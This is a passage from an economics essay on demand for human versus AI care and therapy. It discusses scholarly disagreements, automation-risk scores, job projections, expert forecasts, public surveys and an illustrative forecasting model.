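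This objection seems stronger for entertainment than for care. Someone who watches a play gives up whatever else she could have watched that evening, but a patient who needs a bath spends the time whether a nurse or a robot gives it. A lonely resident of a care home may have many hours she would be glad to fill. The objection could still apply to her if machines became better company than people. Most of Shi and colleagues' participants already chose to talk to an AI rather than a stranger.

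Trammell also points out that human service isn't the only thing that will stay scarce. Natural beaches, historical artefacts and minerals are limited, and companies can use patents to restrict supply. Mining makes up 1.2% of the US economy, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6%. If scarce things come to absorb most spending, it isn't obvious that human performances will get the largest share.

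Other machine-made goods might never lose their appeal. A country may want more weapons, or a company more advertising, because its rival has more. People might also pay almost any amount for extra years of life. Rich people can compete for status over who owns the most capital, which requires no human service.

### Trammell and Imas's disagreement

Imas discusses Trammell's view at the end of his essay, and the two continued the argument in the comments below it. They disagree about what we can learn from today's rich about how other people would live if they became rich. Imas had argued that billionaires buy plenty of other things but spend much of their time and money on relational products such as handmade clothes, art and hand-prepared food, and that other people might do the same once they are rich enough.

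Trammell replied that since the Dark Ages the rich have spent more than the poor on human performers and artisans. Average incomes have since grown hundreds of times, but the share of spending that goes to human performers is still close to zero. He compared studying billionaires to using the budget of someone with 40 times the average income in medieval England to predict the budget of an American with $40,000 today. Both are rich by medieval standards, but the American can buy things that didn't exist then.

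Imas answered that performers are the wrong example, because the relational sector includes care, education, hospitality and therapy. He expects machines to take over the routine parts of these jobs, which would make the human part more central to what customers buy. He also rejected the medieval comparison. A modern billionaire who buys a handmade chair could have bought a good factory-made one, an option no medieval lord had, so her choice is better evidence that she prefers human work.

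Trammell agreed that the relational share of spending may have risen a lot if medicine and coffee count as partly relational. Imas admitted that he had overstated the difference between their questions, since both were asking whether new products would outweigh the shift towards human service.

Imas's reply is more convincing for chairs than for nurses. No robot can do a private nurse's job, so a billionaire who hires a nurse isn't choosing a person over a machine. Trammell notes in the Forethought essay that nursing, teaching and haircutting have kept their workers mainly because machines couldn't do the work. We therefore can't infer from current spending on nurses how much people would still spend on them if machines could do the job. Trammell's historical evidence has the opposite weakness, since it mostly concerns performers and goods, and people may tire of a singer more easily than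 they stop needing care.

### Whether people want a human at any cost

The economist Daniel Susskind considers what work would be left for people if machines became better at every task. He argues that some would remain even if nobody cared whether a person or a machine did it, because machines would concentrate on the tasks where their advantage is greatest, and leaving people idle would be wasteful. But he warns that the remaining work might not pay enough to live on.

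He then distinguishes the process of a task from its outcome, which is the distinction between process value and outcome value. People may prefer a human process for its beauty, as with a hand-carved statue, or because they admire the achievement. Chess computers have beaten the best players for decades, yet people still watch humans play. People may also want empathy. Machines can already recognise what someone feels, but Susskind doubts that they can share the feeling unless they become conscious. A dying patient who wants someone to feel her suffering with her can't get that from a machine that only describes it accurately.

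Some people think a human ought to do certain work, such as sentencing a criminal or making a life-or-death medical decision, regardless of their own personal preference. Such beliefs could protect jobs even where customers would accept a machine, because voters can turn the beliefs into law. Susskind thinks these beliefs will last only if they don't depend on humans getting better results than machines.

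Susskind doubts that ordinary preferences for human service are absolute. If they were, a patient would choose the human doctor however many more illnesses the machine caught. Economists call such preferences *lexicographic*, because they work like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only if the first is the same. Evidence from medicine supports his doubt. In Pearce and colleagues' breast screening experiment, the predicted majority choosing specialists over an AI working alone shrank considerably when the AI was more accurate and faster. Tastes can also change, and people may one day prefer some services because a machine provides them.

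Rising incomes would not remove this trade-off. Richer people may mind a human's higher price less, but a human's mistakes would matter just as much to them. In the invented group, 60% choose the human at equal prices. If the machine's better results lowered D by 1, only 36% would choose the human, even if they were all so rich that they ignored the price. Richer patients may also be willing to pay more for an accurate diagnosis, so higher incomes could increase demand for the machine as well as for the nurse.

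## Forecasting AI in caring roles

A forecast of AI in caring work has to predict both what machines will be able to do and how often people will use them instead of a person. Most published forecasts deal mainly with what machines can do. When forecasters consider the preference for human care at all, they usually count it as part of how hard a job is to automate, or list it among many reasons why AI might spread slowly.

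### An early forecast of computer therapy

Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966), in *A computer method of psychotherapy*, described a program that conducted therapy through typed conversation. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote a similar program called ELIZA, quoted their expectations in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Colby and his colleagues thought that if the method worked, hospitals short of therapists could use it, and one computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour. They expected therapists to help design and run the program, not to be replaced by it.

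The passage contains no date, so we cannot score it against a deadline. Decades later, Colby still described himself in *Human-Computer Conversation in A Cognitive Therapy Program* as a psychiatrist interested in using computers for psychotherapy, but computer therapy had not become a routine hospital service.

Computers have since far exceeded the capacity that Colby and his co-authors imagined. By OpenAI's 2025 figures, ChatGPT received about 48 million messages a day about relationships and personal reflection, or roughly two million an hour, though from users of a general chatbot rather than psychiatric hospital patients. The delay of almost 60 years probably had little to do with a preference for human therapists, because for most of that time no program could hold a convincing conversation. Japan's government was also too hopeful about care robots, again mainly because the machines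 weren't ready.

### Scores for how easily machines could do a job

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 US occupations. They labelled 70 occupations by hand and used a statistical model to score the rest. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, explain that about 47% of US jobs were in occupations with a probability above 70%. People often misread that figure as a forecast that 47% of jobs would disappear.

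Frey and Osborne thought three things held automation back: perceiving and handling objects, creativity, and social intelligence. A nurse's job scored low for automation risk because computers couldn't do the social and physical parts, not because patients would refuse a machine that could. If AI gets better at those parts, the score should rise even if patients' preferences stay the same. Broady and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which several language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for people. That result weakens the original reason for a therapist's low score, but the tests didn't measure whether clients want an AI therapist.

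The scores for caring jobs varied widely. Registered nurses had about a 1% probability of automation, but personal care aides, who help older and disabled people with daily tasks, had 74%. The US now counts these aides together with home health aides, and their combined number grew from about 2.7 million in 2014 to roughly four million in 2024. The 74% was therefore a poor guide to employment over that decade. But Frey and Osborne were estimating what was technically possible, and suggested only loosely that automation might take a decade or two.

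*Generative AI and the Future of Work*, a 2023 update to an earlier forecast, still forecasts that in-person work will be hard to automate, but that AI will take over more of the social interaction that happens online. By that reasoning, a therapist who sees clients by video is more exposed to automation than a nurse on a ward.

Broady and colleagues compared Frey and Osborne's original scores with changes in employment between 2019 and 2024. Jobs fell by an average of 3% in occupations with high scores and 6% in those with moderate scores, while occupations with low scores did better. Telemarketing, which Frey and Osborne had given a 99% probability of automation, lost half its jobs.

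The gap between the high and moderate groups depends on a single occupation, people who model for photographs. Their number rose by 131%, and the average gives each occupation the same weight. Without them, jobs in the high-scoring group fell by about 6%, the same as in the moderate group. The comparison also covers only 70 occupations, which Broady and colleagues included because they ranked very high or very low on another measure of exposure to AI.

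A few forecasters have tried to account for preferences directly. Korn Ferry's *What Human Preference Means in Practice* describes a score for each kind of work, which is the percentage by which to reduce estimates of what AI could technically do. Its illustrative scores range from about 18% for database support to about 38% for diversity and inclusion work, with sensitive health and well-being work among the highest. If AI could technically do 80% of a job with a score of 38%, companies could expect to use it for about 50% of the job (0.8 × 0.62).

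Korn Ferry's method uses ratings of work by language models and the firm's own experts, not data on customers' choices. A fixed reduction also can't be right at every price. In the invented group described at the start, 60% choose the human when the prices are equal, but only 36% do when the human costs $10 more.

### Official job projections

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that between 2024 and 2034 the number of home health and personal care aides would grow by 17%, mental health and substance abuse counsellors by 17%, and registered nurses by 5%. An ageing population explains much of the projected growth in aides and nurses.

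These projections don't isolate a preference for human care. If every patient would accept a robot nurse but no hospital could buy one, the Bureau would still project more nurses. As with waiters, the number of care workers can rise while machines do a growing share of the work.

The Bureau projected that the number of registered nurses would grow by 16% from 2014 to 2024, from 2.75 million to 3.19 million. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the Bureau's count for May 2024 as 3.28 million, about 3% above the projection. That is impressive for a ten-year forecast, but because no machine could do a nurse's job during those years, it is weak evidence of how well the Bureau would predict nursing jobs if one could.

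### Expert panels and AI companions

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a US research organisation, set up a panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, and people from industry and policy. Murphy and colleagues report the panel's first forecasts. The institute also polls the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions).

One question asked how the number of service jobs would change by the end of 2027 and 2030. All three groups generally expected no significant losses. But the question combined five very different occupations:

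| Occupation | Jobs, May 2024 | Change from May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | 3,282,010 | +3.4% |
| Customer service representatives | 2,725,930 | −4.6% |
| Waiters | 2,302,690 | +2.9% |
| Elementary school teachers | 1,393,310 | −1.2% |
| Childcare workers | 520,180 | +4.6% |
| All five | 10,224,120 | +0.4% |

If AI eliminated a fifth of the customer service jobs, growth of about 17% in nursing would fully offset the loss in the group's total. A correct forecast for the group could therefore be badly wrong about caring work. Some panelists treated the occupations differently in their written explanations. They argued that people intrinsically prefer humans in many of these roles and that longer lives would create more care jobs, while others thought customer service was vulnerable.

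Experts also forecast what share of US adults would report using AI for companionship at least once a day. The median expert expected 15% by 2030 and 30% by 2040, up from 6% in a July 2025 poll by AP-NORC, a research centre. The first forecast deadline is January 1, 2028, so nobody can score these forecasts yet.

The result may depend heavily on which poll the institute uses. AP-NORC let respondents decide what companionship meant. For the final answer, the institute will also accept polls about daily use for emotional support or social interaction. A woman who asks a chatbot for advice after a bad day at work might count in 2028 although she wouldn't have in 2025.

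Polls taken since then already differ by more than the growth the experts expect. In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that only 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship at any frequency, below the 6% who had reported daily use seven months earlier. In May 2026, an Elon University survey put the share of "AI companion users" at 27%. *The Age of Companion Bots Has Arrived* (Rainie, 2026) lists the uses that qualified, which include amusement as well as romantic chat and talking about feelings. Shimabukuro (2026) points out that someone who asks for a limerick about her cat could count as a companion user.

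Poor definitions have already made at least one forecast impossible to check. On the forecasting site Metaculus, MaxR (2021) asked in *What will be the largest customer base of a single romantic AI* how many customers the biggest romantic AI companion would have before 2025. The 83 forecasters' combined answer was 5.84 million. In February 2025, the site marked the result as "Ambiguous".

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the panel also forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert forecast was 2050 and the median superforecaster forecast was 2047. Such an AI would be better at therapy than most therapists, but clients might still choose a person.

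AI could reach that level in therapy much earlier, because the milestone also requires it to outperform professionals in every other occupation of this kind. If it did, clients' preferences would begin to limit its use before these dates. Professionals may not predict those preferences well. For example, recruiters underestimated the AI interviewer in the Philippines.

The institute plans to ask its experts in December 2030 whether "cultural resistance" significantly slowed the adoption of AI. But the category combines a preference for humans with fear of job losses and inequality, so a yes won't show how much the preference mattered.

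### Jobs that the public would keep human

A Harvard survey came closer to measuring how firmly people want human care. Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* explains that participants rated a sample of the occupations twice, first considering AI as it was in 2025 and then imagining AI that did the job better than a human at a lower cost. They also rated how morally repugnant it would be to use AI in each occupation.

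The public supported automating 30% of the occupations with 2025's AI, and 58% if AI were better and cheaper. About 12% remained off limits because people found automating them morally wrong, and the other 30% or so were in between. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (SUFE Academic Newsletter, 2026) mentions bakers and nuclear reactor operators among the jobs people were reluctant to automate.

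*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) measured repugnance toward AI in different jobs on a scale from 1 to 7. By this measure, caring jobs were among the most protected from automation.

| Job | How repugnant people found using AI |
|---|---|
| File clerks | 2.17 |
| Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 |
| Judges in administrative cases | 5.62 |
| Couples and family therapists | 5.64 |
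| Childcare workers | 5.86 |
| Clergy | 5.91 |

In the survey, neither a lower price nor better performance overcame the preference for human therapists and childcare workers. This appears to conflict with Susskind's argument that few people would want a human at any cost, but the respondents didn't have to pay for a therapist or go without one. They were also judging whether society should automate an occupation rather than choosing a service for themselves, and someone who opposes replacing therapists with AI can still ask a chatbot for help.

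The results are probably more useful for predicting laws than for predicting how many people will use AI for care. Voters who find AI therapy repugnant may support restrictions like those in Illinois, even if some of them use chatbots privately. About 94% of respondents favoured using AI to help human workers, according to the SUFE Academic Newsletter. A therapist could therefore hand much of her preparation and paperwork to AI without losing public support.

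The study also can't place borderline occupations precisely, because it collected 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation. The 12% is a share of occupations, not workers, so file clerks count as much as childcare workers. Riley warns that people may feel less comfortable with automation once it is no longer hypothetical. Experience could also make them more comfortable, as it seems to have done for some riders of driverless cars.

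Wheeler and colleagues' November 2026 survey of everyday tasks gives a less absolute picture. They asked people how much of a task they would want AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task).

| Area of life | Average answer | Wanted AI to do none of it |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% |

People were least willing to involve AI in mental health, but about two-thirds of answers still gave it some role. Among those who were open to some AI and described how it should support them in distress, 92% wanted it to assist or work alongside them; one person wanted a sounding board.

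A lack of trust seems to explain part of the reluctance. Trust in AI averaged 2.49 out of 5 for mental health and 3.32 for travel. In Wheeler and colleagues' statistical model, each extra point of trust is associated with a score 0.47 points higher on the automation scale. The difference in trust would therefore account for about 0.39 points (0.83 × 0.47) of the 0.89-point gap between the two areas, or a little under half. The model doesn't establish that trust causes willingness, but if trust does, a chatbot with a good record could win over some people, though much of the gap would remain.

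Even this survey may be weak evidence about how people choose between a therapist and an AI. Many of its tasks, such as working out how to cope with stress, are things people often do for themselves, so a person who didn't want an AI may not have wanted a therapist either. The respondents also knew AI unusually well, and 62% had a positive attitude towards it, so the general public might be more reluctant. Its results, like Friis and Riley's, are stated preferences.

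### A forecast in three steps

A better forecast would start with how many people can get human care. It would then estimate how many of them choose a human when AI is also available, and what everyone else does.

Suppose 100 people want emotional support. Forty can get support from a human, while the other 60 can't afford one or can't find one with open appointments. Of the 40 with a choice, 24 choose the human over AI. Of the other 60, half use AI and half get no support.

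- Humans serve 40 × 0.6 = 24 people.
- AI serves 40 × 0.4 = 16 people who chose it, plus 60 × 0.5 = 30 who had no human option, for a total of 46.
- The remaining 30 get nothing.

AI serves almost twice as many people as humans do, but only 16 of its 46 users chose it when a human was available. If the 60 people without access to a human have the same tastes as the others, a majority of all 100 would have chosen a human if they could.

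The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. For price and habit, it uses the logit model with the same invented values as before.

| Change | Served by a human | Served by AI | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 46 | 30 |
| 85% choose the human instead of 60% | 34 | 36 | 30 |
| The human costs $10 more | 14 | 56 | 30 |
| Everyone with a choice used AI last time | 17 | 53 | 30 |
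| AI gets much better | 14 | 68 | 18 |
| 80 people can get a human instead of 40 | 48 | 42 | 10 |
| The law bans AI support and everyone obeys | 40 | 0 | 60 |

Price and habit change only the decisions of the 40 people with a choice, but better AI also affects the others. In this row, the assumed improvement lowers the human's advantage, D, by 1 and raises the share of people without a human who use AI from 50% to 70%. Of AI's 22 extra users, 12 would otherwise have had no support and 10 would have chosen a human.

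Doubling access to humans doubles the number of people they serve but reduces the number of AI users by only four. Of the 40 people who gain access, 20 would otherwise have used AI, and 16 of them still do. The other 20 would have had no service at all. A government that hired thousands of therapists could therefore help many people without reducing chatbot use much.

The ban has the largest effect on AI's share, but it doubles the number of people without support. The row is based on the generous assumption that human carers have time for the 16 people who would have chosen AI. In practice, many people would probably ignore a ban or use a general chatbot instead, as they can in Illinois.

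Some of these changes are much bigger than others, so it is fairer to compare changes of ten percentage points.

| Increase of ten percentage points in | Extra people served by a human | Extra people served by AI |
|---|---|---|
| The share who can get a human | +6 | −1 |
| The share with a choice who choose the human | +4 | −4 |
| The share without a choice who use AI | 0 | +6 |

How many people get human care depends most on access, and how many use AI depends most on what people do when they can't get a human. Surveys about whether people prefer humans don't measure access or what people do without it. Their results would matter more if human care were easier to get. A ten-point change in preference would move nine people if 90 out of 100 could get a human, but only four if 40 could.

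Estimates of that preference also vary too much for a precise forecast. When Wenger and colleagues offered empathetic replies, participants chose the human about 58% of the time, close to the 60% in the example. In one of Shi and colleagues' experiments with live chats, only 30% asked for the human. Using 30% in the example would leave humans serving 12 people and AI 58. Both groups chose between an AI and a stranger, so a forecast for therapy would need evidence from people choosing between an AI and a therapist.

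### Whether results from shops apply to care

Much of the best evidence about real choices comes from shops, deliveries and call centres. The factors that influence those choices seem to carry over to care better than the rates at which people choose machines. For example, it is reasonable to expect patients to use a machine more when the wait for a human is longer, but not to expect a third of them to use one because a third of grocery transactions go through self-checkout.

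Waiting is the clearest influence common to shopping and care. A shopper may use a machine to avoid a few minutes in a queue, while a therapy client may have to wait months. In the German skin cancer experiment, a modest fee and a long wait outweighed the preference for a doctor.

Shame works similarly in care, and may be a stronger influence there because patients have more to hide. It drew students to the robot and made patients more willing to report abuse on a screen. Familiarity also matters in both settings. People who were reluctant to talk to an AI became more willing after they tried it, just as a shopper may find a self-checkout easier the second time.

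One reason to doubt the comparison is that machines are easier to judge in shops than in caring roles. A shopper can check the receipt, and a customer soon knows whether a chatbot has found her parcel. A client may need months to find out whether therapy is helping, and a parent may never learn how a robot treated a toddler while nobody was watching. People will therefore learn more slowly which caring machines to trust, and a single frightening failure could put many of them off.

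The need for touch is a good reason not to apply the evidence on automated service to nursing and elder care, but it doesn't justify excluding therapy. Self-checkout works because customers can scan their own items, whereas a frail man can't lift himself into a wheelchair. Therapy doesn't require physical help, and psychiatry has kept more of its visits remote than any other specialty.

Long relationships make the comparison harder still. A shopper may spend less than a minute with a cashier, and any other cashier would do, but a client who has seen the same therapist for three years would have to explain her life again to anyone new. In the logit model, this is a habit effect that favours the human and probably grows with each session. Existing clients may therefore stay with their therapists while new ones start with AI, in which case today's clients would be a poor guide to the next generation's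 choices. An AI that remembers years of conversations could build the same kind of loyalty.

The most important difference between shopping and care may be who pays. Groceries usually cost the same at staffed and self-service tills, but an insurer can make human care far more expensive for the patient than AI. Suppose it offers a free chatbot and charges $50 for each session with a therapist. In the invented group where 60% choose the human at equal prices, only about 1% would pay the $50. In the group that cares much less about money (b = 0.02), 36% would. If the insurer covered both options in full, 60% of each group would choose the therapist. The insurer's decision would change the outcome far more than any plausible difference between shoppers' and patients' tastes.
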